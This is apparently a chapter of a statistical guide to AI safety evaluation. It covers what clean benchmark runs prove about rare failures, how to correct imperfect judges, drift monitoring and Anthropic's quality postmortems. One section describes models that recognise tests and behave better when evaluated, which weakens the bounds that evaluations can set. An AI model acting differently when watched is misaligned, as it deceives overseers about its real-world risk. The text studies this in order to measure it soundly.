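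With 520 prompts, a clean result has a probability of 59% if the effect's rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.77, so an evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44%. The clean result is therefore almost no evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides the odds of the higher rate by nearly 14.

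The table shows how many clean trials a given reduction requires when the acceptable rate is half the higher one.

| Higher rate | Halve the odds | Reduce them tenfold | Reduce them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds of the higher rate must fall before deployment depends on how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, deployment makes sense only when those odds are below 1 to 100. If they start even, they must fall a hundredfold.

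Kaur calls the largest change in the odds that one result can produce within a given budget its evidential ceiling. With 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the higher rate is below

2 × ln 2/100,000 = 0.0014%

Kaur concludes that in such cases evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. But the boundary depends on Kaur's assumption that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible, and ten times as many trials would lower it tenfold. It would also fall, to 0.0007%, if the higher rate were compared with a rate of practically zero instead of with half the higher rate.

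*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in a small set is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest ones to predict the risk across the number of queries expected in deployment. This takes far fewer trials than counting failures, but it assumes that the trend continues and that future queries resemble the tested ones.

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether a clean result would be informative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), on content moderation, recommends reporting each result as a finding, no finding or uninformative, and fixing the boundary between the last two before extracting the data. By that standard, 520 clean prompts are uninformative about a rate of 0.1%.

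### A clean result compared with one failure

One observed failure may seem more informative than any number of successes, but this is true only below a certain rate. The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is

(p₁/p₀) × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻¹

The next table shows how much each result changes the odds with 520 trials, and in which direction.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | No failures | One failure |
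|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 times, towards the lower rate | 6.8 times, towards the lower rate |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.7 times, towards the lower rate | 1.2 times, towards the higher rate |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 times, towards the lower rate | 1.5 times, towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 times, towards the lower rate | 1.95 times, towards the higher rate |

Suppose an evaluator runs 520 trials to distinguish between two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the evaluator would expect no failures under either hypothesis, so seeing none is uninformative. A single failure would be surprising under both but about twice as likely at the higher rate. If the higher rate is 1%, the evaluator would expect about five failures at that rate, so seeing none is strong evidence against it. Zero failures and one failure are equally strong evidence, in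 opposite directions, when the higher rate is about ln 2/n, where n is the number of trials. For 520 trials, that is 0.13%.

Kaur's example of a clean result outweighing a failure compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials. The higher rate predicts about five failures, so even a single failure favours the lower rate, as a clean result does. When the lower rate is half the higher, a clean result over 520 trials outweighs a single failure that favours the higher rate only if the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

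All this concerns how often a model fails. No number of clean trials can rule out that a model is able to produce a certain output, though one confirmed example is enough to show that it is.

### Why detection rates matter more than the number of trials

The failure rate in a test depends on the test procedure as well as the model. The formula for Λ can therefore use detection rates, which are the probabilities that one trial reveals a problem in a model with elevated risk (replacing p₁) and in an acceptable model (replacing p₀).

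Suppose the detection rates are 90% for a risky model and 10% for an acceptable one. A clean trial is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model, so it reduces the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. A benchmark with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If the detection rates are 90% and 85%, five clean trials reduce the odds only by a factor of 7.6. If both are 90%, clean trials provide no evidence, because they are equally likely for both kinds of model. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, not as estimates for real procedures.

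A high detection rate is therefore not enough to make a procedure informative. Evaluators also need to know how often the procedure flags the same problem in acceptable models. They can measure the detection rate with a positive control, such as a model known to have the problem. The rate in acceptable models is harder to measure, but an upper limit on it is a safe substitute because using it can only understate the evidence.

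Such procedures often take many steps, but if an examiner chooses each question based on the previous answers, the whole session is one trial.

### Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight evaluation suites. The table gives results for five of them, assuming independent prompts.

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper limit if there are no failures | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 1% | Chance of no failures at a true rate of 0.1% |
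|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | Below 0.1% | 12.2% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, seven of the eight suites would have a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, but none would have that high a chance if the rate were 0.1%. Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than setting a limit on one model's rate. The power to detect a reduction from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% for XSTest to 59% for SafetyBench, and reaching 80% power would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

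Kaur's audit compares the suites only by size, since it assumes the same failure rates for all of them and varies the number of prompts. The smallest suite, XSTest, has 250 prompts that check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures harmful answers. The finding that current suites are large enough to detect failure rates around 1% but too small for much rarer failures does not depend on these details.

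A clean result also puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most of the queries were ordinary requests, so the benchmarks may be closer to prompts from deliberate misuse. Kaur knew of no large public collection of such prompts.

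### Clustered trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but many suites contain variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts are ten versions each of 52 templates, and the correlation ρ between results from the same template is 0.1. As with other dependent items, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The effective number of trials is 520/1.9 = 274, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.58%.

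This correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of the number of failures, not the probability of having none. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, this model gives a limit of 0.82%, so the simple correction is too cautious here. Bay and Yearick prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that differences in success rates between clusters always make a run with no successes more likely than (1 − p)ⁿ. The same proof applies to failures, so ignoring such clustering makes the limit too low.

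Correlations in real evaluations can be much higher than 0.1:

- In *Who Gets Named* (2026), with about 20 responses per prompt, the correlation was 0.258, so 2,400 responses were worth 407 independent ones.
- Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 99 coding problems five times each. The median correlation was 0.74, so the 495 runs were worth about 124.
- MGSM presents each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Miller found that allowing for this multiplied the standard error by 1.88, which makes the 2,500 questions worth about 700.
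- On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same answer by the same judge were worth fewer than two independent ratings.

#### Rare failures in a few prompts

These examples involve fairly common outcomes. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) studied rare failures in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 safety prompts 150 times each on Gemma 3n E4B, a small open model, and 0.63% of the responses were unsafe. If every prompt had had the same risk, about 3,490 would have failed at least once, but only 290 did. Those 290 failed about 12% of the time on average.

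An evaluator who picked 20 of these prompts at random and ran each 150 times would therefore see no failures about 35% of the time. In those cases, applying the rule of three to the 3,000 runs would give an upper limit of 0.1%, less than a sixth of the true rate. Running 3,000 different prompts once each would almost certainly have revealed failures.

A few repetitions also give little information about a single prompt. Of the 5,610 prompts with no failures in a separate set of five runs, 214 (3.8%) failed at least once in the 150 runs. Five clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Some of these failures may be grading errors, because the automatic judge agreed with a human on only 80% of sampled responses.

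Broadwater and Broadwater also tested whether the results of the five runs could be used to predict which clean prompts would fail later. They trained a classifier on those results and ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk. The top tenth contained 19% of the prompts that later failed, and 25% for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Extra runs on the top tenth are so about twice as likely to reveal a failing prompt as runs on randomly chosen prompts.

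#### Choosing the unit

The unit an evaluator counts can change the limit considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false signals in 20 components of a system, which gives a limit of 13.9%. Counting each component under each operating regime gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but results for the same component may be correlated. The protocol bases its safety conclusion on the 20 components, which is the more cautious choice.

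Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and on four of 328 prompts (1.2%) the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The per-response rate is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

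### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model recognises a share w of the trials as tests and never fails on those. Only the other trials can reveal a failure, so the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

3/((1 − w)n)

k is then 1 − w in the general bound from a missing effect. If the model recognises 90% of 520 trials, the limit rises from 0.58% to 5.8%. If it recognises all of them, the result sets no limit, however many trials the evaluator runs.

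Recognition can also affect all trials at once. Suppose a risky model has an 80% chance of recognising the whole suite as a test, in which case it passes every trial. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then cannot fall below 0.8. A clean result can therefore lower an evaluator's probability that the model is risky from 50% to no less than 44%, however many trials are run. Kaur makes the more general point that if all the answers depend on one decision by the model, they cannot contain more information about its safety than that decision does. A positive control may not reveal the problem, because the control model may not recognise the test.

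The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which explicit mentions of being tested had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved, and another in which such mentions raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate.

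Counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning can underestimate w, which makes the limit too low. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely in tests without mentioning the tests.

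## Bounding judge errors and drift in monitoring data

A company that deploys a language model cannot have experts read every conversation, so it usually has a judge flag the ones in which the model misbehaved. The flagged share equals the true rate only if the judge makes no errors or its errors cancel out. A change in that share shows a change in the model only if the users and the judge have stayed the same.

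### Correcting a flagged rate

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of true cases that it flags. (This has nothing to do with sensitivity analysis.) Its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. The flagged rate q is the sum of the true cases, π × Se, and the false alarms, (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Solving for the true rate π, as in the earlier correction for a judge that grades benchmark answers, gives

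π = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmless and harmful conversations at the same rate.

Suppose the judge flags 0.6% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | True rate |
|---|---|
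| 99.4% | 0 |
| 99.5% | 0.13% |
| 99.8% | 0.50% |
| 100% | 0.75% |

Nearly all the conversations are harmless, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more flags than the true cases do. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. With a specificity of 99.8%, lowering the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 70% raises the estimated true rate only from 0.50% to 0.57%.

The correction also has a random error, because evaluators estimate Se and Sp from a limited number of cases. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* bases its confidence interval on the variance

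[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/J²

where n is the number of monitored conversations, and experts have labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones for calibration. With 100,000 monitored conversations, 2,000 harmless ones, 200 harmful ones and a specificity of 99.5%, the standard error is 0.20 points. The estimate itself is only 0.13%. About 98% of the variance comes from the uncertainty in specificity, so monitoring more conversations would hardly help.

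### What experts should review

The same paper examines when a corrected judge is more precise than experts labelling a random sample. None of the seven judges it tested was more precise on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The requirement is very strict for rare behaviour, where a judge with 80% sensitivity must have a false alarm rate below about half the behaviour's true rate.

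Experts can also review the flagged conversations, so that the specificity isn't needed. If they read all 600 flagged conversations out of 100,000 and confirm 100, the confirmed cases make up 0.1% of all conversations. Dividing by the sensitivity gives a true rate of 0.125%. The table compares three uses of 600 expert labels when the true rate is about 0.13%, treating the sensitivity as known.

| What the experts label | Standard error (points) |
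|---|---|
| 600 harmless conversations, to estimate specificity | 0.36 |
| 600 random conversations, to count harmful ones directly | 0.14 |
| The 600 flagged conversations | 0.01 |

After reviewers check the flags, the main uncertainty is the judge's sensitivity. If sensitivity is between 60% and 95%, the true rate is between 0.11% and 0.17%. Teams often measure sensitivity on harmful conversations they wrote themselves, which may be easier to recognise than real ones.

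A random sample of unflagged conversations gives a limit that does not depend on such examples. If experts read 3,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the rule of three limits the missed cases to 0.1% of conversations. Adding the confirmed 0.1% gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on the true rate. This limit does not account for chance variation in the confirmed cases or mistakes by the experts.

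### A judge calibrated on different data

A specificity of 99.8% on test prompts may not hold for real conversations. Without information about specificity, the true rate in the example could be from 0 to 0.75%. Specificity cannot be below 99.4%, because the false alarms would then outnumber the flags. An evaluator who thinks specificity is 0 to 0.3 points lower on real conversations than on the test prompts can narrow the range for the true rate to 0.13% to 0.50%.

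More generally, suppose sensitivity and specificity on the new data differ from the calibration by ΔSe and ΔSp. The corrected rate is then wrong by

(π × ΔSe − (1 − π) × ΔSp)/J

where J comes from the calibration. Division by J makes the correction risky with a weak judge. If J is 0.9, a three-point fall in specificity raises the estimate of a rare behaviour by about 3.3 points. If J is 0.3, it raises the estimate by about ten.

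In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied how calibrating the judge once and reusing the result affects comparisons between models. In his simulations with a true gap of five points, the correction made the comparison worse when J was 0.3 for one model and had reached 0.6 for the other.

He also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

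| Method | Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as judge (points) | Gemma's lead with Gemma 4 31B as judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The confidence intervals in the first two rows exclude zero, so an evaluator would have confidently named the wrong model as better. Separate calibrations avoid this, but their intervals are at least about 100 points wide.

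PPI++ starts from the average of expert labels on a sample of the model's own answers. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's average score on all the answers and its average on that sample. When the judge is poor, the multiple is close to zero and the estimate relies on the expert labels. PPI++ was the only method that identified the right model in biology, although it overestimated that model's lead.

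The choice between the two corrections depends on what stays the same between the calibration data and the new data. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that methods like PPI++ become biased if the true rate differs between them. Rogan–Gladen is unaffected by this difference as long as Se and Sp stay the same. Monitoring teams often add extra harmful conversations to a calibration set because real ones are rare. When they do, Rogan–Gladen is the safer choice.

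#### Checking whether calibration carries over

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval. He treats an interval that excludes zero as a strong warning but does not consider one that includes zero sufficient reassurance. In mathematics, the intervals for both judges included zero and the models were practically tied, yet the shared calibration gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

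One reason is low power. The first judge's interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to 0.02, so the true difference could be large. J can also stay the same while the judge becomes more lenient. If the judge's acceptance rate rises by five percentage points for both right and wrong answers from one model, J does not change, but the formula above gives a bias of 5/J points. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

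In his checklist for reports, Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether a result is raw or corrected, how they calibrated the judge, and whether they used the same calibration for every model. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with confidence intervals, and state which sources of random variation each interval covers. If J is low or differs between the models, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

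### Modelling the gap between human and AI ratings

If a judge's errors depend on something observable, such as the length of an answer, an evaluator can adjust for it. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model for this called Bridge. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score Zʰ that determines how people rate it. The judge's score is

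Zˡ = β × Zʰ + γ × X

where X is a feature such as length, γ is the extra credit or penalty that the judge gives for it compared with people, and β allows for a difference in scale. Bridge can use several features at once.

Nobody observes Zʰ, so Maia Polo and colleagues fit the model in three steps:

1. They obtain the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either directly from the model's output probabilities or by sampling its rating many times.
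2. They convert these probabilities into the score Zˡ. For a yes-or-no judgment, this is the log-odds of "yes".
3. They use a logistic regression to predict human ratings from Zˡ and the features, which gives estimates of β and γ.

Suppose the judge gives an answer an 80% chance of being acceptable, or log-odds of 1.39. The answer is 100 words longer than average and, according to the fit, the judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds for the extra length. With β = 1, the corrected log-odds are 0.89, so the predicted chance that a person would accept the answer is 71%.

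Maia Polo and colleagues tested six judges on data from Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a benchmark with numerical ratings. Bridge predicted human ratings better than the judges' own probabilities did, even without any features. The fit also gives a p-value for each γ, so an evaluator can test which features the judge treats differently from people.

This is useful for monitoring when, for example, real answers are longer than those in the calibration set, because the correction can account for the difference. However, it works only for features the evaluator has thought to include, and only if γ is the same in both datasets. Bridge also takes human ratings as the target, so if people prefer long answers for no good reason, it will reproduce that preference.

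### Bias-bounded judging

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, do not need human labels. They limit how much a judge's scores can change when something irrelevant changes, such as the formatting of an answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The judge scores a fixed set of answers.
2. The evaluator changes the formatting of an answer, has the judge score the set again, and repeats this many times. Δ is the root-mean-square change in the scores.
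3. The evaluator pulls all the scores towards a central value, which makes Δ smaller.
4. The evaluator adds random noise to the scores.

The guarantee is that a random change of the same kind will move the final scores by more than a tolerance τ with probability at most δ. It requires

Δ × √(2/δ) < τ

With δ = 1% and τ = 0.5, Δ must be below 0.035.

Feuer and colleagues applied the method to four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 61% to 99%, and most combinations of judge and bias exceeded 80%. The abstract gives a tolerance of 0.5, but the list of experimental settings gives 0.05, so it is unclear how strict the guarantee was.

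The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The paper's formula gives the largest amount of noise the guarantee allows, and less noise also satisfies it, so the guarantee comes from shrinking the scores toward each other. If Δ is 0.35, the evaluator must shrink them more than tenfold. This reduces a formatting bias and every true difference between models by the same factor, so the bias stays just as large relative to those differences. A high correlation with the original scores does not show that the bias is gone either, because those scores contained it.

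The guarantee covers the biases that the evaluator measured and any others that are no larger. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate. The measurement of Δ is probably more useful to an evaluator than the guarantee, because the evaluator can use it as the range of a sensitivity parameter for formatting.

### Detecting drift

Suppose a monitor runs 200 independent tasks a day and the system succeeds at 90% of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two days at the 5% level, the difference must be about

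2.80 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1/200) = 8.4 points

Comparing two periods of 30 days lowers this to about 1.5 points, but then the evaluator has to wait a month.

#### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small daily shortfalls, so it can detect a lasting drop without a fixed comparison period. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for factory inspection. To detect a fall from 90% to 87%:

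1. Calculate the expected number of failures per day, which is 20 at a success rate of 90% and 26 at 87%.
2. Take the midpoint, 23.
3. Each day, add the number of failures minus 23 to a running total.
4. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 15.

| Day | Failures | Failures minus 23 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
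| 2 | 19 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | +4 | 4 |
| 4 | 25 | +2 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | +7 | 13 |
| 6 | 24 | +1 | 14 |
| 7 | 28 | +5 | 19 (alarm) |

The total was last at zero on day 2, so the drop probably began around day 3. With these settings, the chart gives a false alarm about once a year and detects a fall to 87% after five to six days on average. Checking each day separately would require a limit of 33 failures for a similar rate of false alarms, and would take about 11 days to detect the same fall.

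The chart assumes that the evaluator knows the normal success rate. An estimate from 30 days of data has a standard error of 0.4 points. If the true rate is 0.4 points below the estimate, false alarms are two or three times as frequent. They are also more frequent if runs on the same day tend to fail together, for instance because the service is busy.

#### Repeated looks at the data

If evaluators repeat an ordinary significance test as monitoring data arrive and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests, even though each test alone has a 5% false alarm rate. When they test all the data so far at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as testing continues without limit.

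An evaluator who knows the number of tests in advance can use a stricter threshold for each one. Otherwise, they need a test that stays valid however often they check it.

One such test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at a success rate of 87% divided by their probability at 90%. It starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.87/0.90 = 0.967 and each failure by 0.13/0.10 = 1.3. If the true success rate is still 90%, the expected factor is

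0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 1

so the ratio has no tendency to grow on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, states that the probability of such a ratio ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check after every run, for as long as they like, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

If the success rate is 87% from the start, the ratio reaches 20 after about 650 runs, or just over three days. The test is slow to detect a later drop because the ratio usually becomes tiny while the system is working normally. After 30 good days, the test would typically take another month to detect a fall to 87%.

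The cumulative-sum chart avoids this problem because the evaluator resets the likelihood ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Otherwise, the chart tracks the same ratio on a logarithmic scale. With these resets, a false alarm will eventually happen.

A compromise is to start a new test every day and divide the 5% false-alarm probability among them. If the test that starts on day j gets a share of 1/(j(j + 1)), the shares add up to 1, and that test can raise an alarm on its own once its ratio reaches 20j(j + 1). A fall to 87% on day 60 then takes about 12 days to detect, compared with five or six for the chart. A chart suits a team that can investigate one false alarm a year. The always-valid test is better when an alarm has serious consequences, such as withdrawing a model.

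### Separating the system, the users and the judge

A rise in flagged conversations can mean that the system has become worse, that users are asking riskier questions, or that the judge has become stricter. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs two measurements besides the live flagged rate. For the first, the current system answers a fixed set of test items, and a judge that never changes grades the answers. For the second, the current judge regrades a fixed set of stored answers.

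| Measurement | Affected by the system | Affected by users | Affected by the current judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversations, current judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed items, frozen judge | Yes | No | No |
| Stored answers, current judge | No | No | Yes |

If only the live rate moves, a change in users is the most likely explanation. The stored answers are a negative control, since their grades should not change. If, out of 1,000 stored answers, the judge now accepts four that it used to reject and rejects three that it used to accept, its acceptance rate has risen by 0.1 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 0.5 points.

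That is precise enough for success rates but not for rare behaviour, where a 0.1-point change in specificity matters. For rare behaviour, the evaluator should store harmless conversations that the judge did not flag and have the judge grade them again. If the judge flags none of 3,000, its specificity on conversations of this kind has probably fallen by at most 0.1 points. With a sensitivity of 80%, a 0.1-point fall could raise the corrected rate by about 0.13 points.

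Using the same tasks every day also reduces random error. Suppose the system always succeeds at 160 of 200 tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. The overall success rate is still 90%, but reusing the tasks lowers the smallest detectable difference between two days from 8.4 to about 6.3 percentage points.

A judge is frozen only if its weights, instructions and software all stay the same. A model used through a provider's service can change even when its name does not. Fixed items can also leak into training data, and they reveal only faults that affect those items.

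### A study of "response drift"

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the gap between a model's answer and a reference answer by experts, rather than a change over time. Each of 47 participants put 62 questions to ten AI systems and rated how faithfully the answers matched the reference, on a scale from 1 (100% deviation) to 5 (0% deviation).

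Claude and Gemini had average deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, while the other eight systems had averages between 77.6% and 80.5%. Aledhari and colleagues used an equivalence test with a margin of five points to show that these eight were practically the same. All 28 pairs passed, and 24 still passed with a margin of three points.

This result is probably right for the five-point margin, but the published confidence intervals do not support it under the paper's stated test, which treats the two systems' scores as unrelated samples. Llama and ChatGPT differ by almost three points, and those intervals imply a standard error of about 2.3 points for the difference. The 90% interval would then run from about −0.9 to 6.6 points, beyond the margin. But every system answered the same questions, and the eight systems' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 across questions. A paired test, which uses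 this correlation, would give an interval of about 1.6 to 4.1 points, within the margin.

The margin is reasonable for the study's purpose because the two groups of systems are about 30 points apart. It would be too wide for monitoring, where a drop of three points can matter. Aledhari and colleagues call their results a snapshot and leave tracking over time to future work.

### Two postmortems from Anthropic

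Anthropic has twice described faults that made Claude worse without its evaluations catching them at first.

#### The faults of 2025

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's responses between August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problems initially looked like normal variation in performance.

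This can happen when a fault affects few requests. According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison (2025), one bug affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August.

Suppose such a bug affects 2% of requests and lowers their success rate from 90% to 60%. The overall rate falls by only 0.6 points. Detecting this by comparing two periods would take about 39,000 runs in each period, so each would last more than six months at 200 runs a day. If the monitor records which server handled each run, the evaluator can compare the servers instead. About 30 runs on the faulty servers, collected in about a week, would be enough to reveal the 30-point difference. Testing many servers separately would take somewhat more runs to avoid false alarms.

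#### The faults of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about its coding agent Claude Code. The models themselves had not changed, but three changes to the software around them had made the results worse:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make responses faster. The Decoder reports that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
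- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. As Willison (2026) quotes from the postmortem, a bug repeated this on every later turn, which made Claude "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to be less wordy. This reduced the quality of its code, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

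Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults.

InfoQ (2026) gives three reasons. Staff used different software versions from the public. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle. The evaluation suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction.

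More data would have helped only with the last of these. Detecting a three-point drop that affects every run takes about 1,570 runs in each of the two periods compared, at a success rate of 90%. An evaluation that always starts a new session cannot detect a bug in idle sessions, however many runs it contains. In the general bound, k is then zero, so a clean result sets no limit on the fault. The same is true of tests on a version that does not contain the fault.

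The lower reasoning effort differs because Anthropic had measured its effect and accepted it. Either the tests underestimated the loss or users cared more about it than Anthropic expected. A small average loss can also include a large loss on a few difficult tasks.

Logs can reveal a fault that success rates miss. Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit, also described by InfoQ, of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from investigating a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all her claims, but it describes faults that closely match these symptoms. A team could monitor such behaviour with separate cumulative-sum charts for each software version and for new and resumed sessions.

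Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, to run a broader set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to release changes gradually. A gradual release also provides a comparison group. If Anthropic randomly chooses which users get a change first, both groups use the product in the same weeks, so a shift in what people ask or how the judge grades should affect both equally.

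## Combining the bounds and reporting the result

An evaluation usually has several possible departures. The way to combine their effects depends on whether the evaluator knows how large each one typically is or only how large it could be.

### Rules for adding errors

Suppose three departures could shift a score by 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 points. If these are the standard deviations of independent errors that average zero, the errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of their total is the square root of the summed squares, which physicists call adding in quadrature:

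√(1.2² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = 1.75

If the numbers are limits, all three errors could reach their limit in the same direction:

1.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 3.0

The 1.75-point figure supports the claim that the total error is typically about that size and, if it is roughly normal, below 3.4 points 95% of the time. The 3.0-point figure supports the claim that the total error cannot exceed three points. Evaluators sometimes add limits in quadrature and wrongly report the resulting 1.75 points as the largest possible error. Even if the errors are independent and every value within the limits is equally likely, the total exceeds 1.75 points about 8% of the time.

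*Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects* derives addition in quadrature by assigning each systematic effect a probability distribution, where probability means degree of belief. Unlike adding limits, adding in quadrature therefore requires a view on how likely the possible values of each effect are.

#### Shared causes

When errors are related, the formula must also include the correlation ρ between them, as Barlow points out. For two errors it is

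σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

If the 1.2 and the 1.0 both come from one judge's leniency and always rise together, they add up to 2.2, and combining that with the 0.8 in quadrature gives a total of 2.34. If they always move in opposite directions, they partly cancel to leave 0.2, and the total is 0.82.

*Hadronic contributions to (g-2) of the leptons*, a physics paper that pools results from many experiments, adds systematic errors linearly within each experiment and treats different experiments as independent. It notes that they are often only partly independent. The same problem arises when an evaluator averages several benchmarks. One judge's errors may add linearly across all the benchmarks it scores, and errors from different judges cancel only partly if the judges had similar training.

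#### One-sided biases

Memorised questions can raise a score but hardly ever lower it. Suppose a score of 80% has a standard error of one point and memorisation has added between zero and two points. The evaluator can centre the interval on 79% and allow for a bias of up to one point either way. The bias-aware interval then runs from 76.4% to 81.6%, so it extends 3.6 points below the score and 1.6 above it.

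It is best to correct for a bias when its size is known. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, consider factories where correcting every reading costs too much. They add biases with their signs, so +2.0 and −1.5 leave +0.5, and subtract any overlap between two estimates of the same bias. They then shift the ends of the interval by the net bias.

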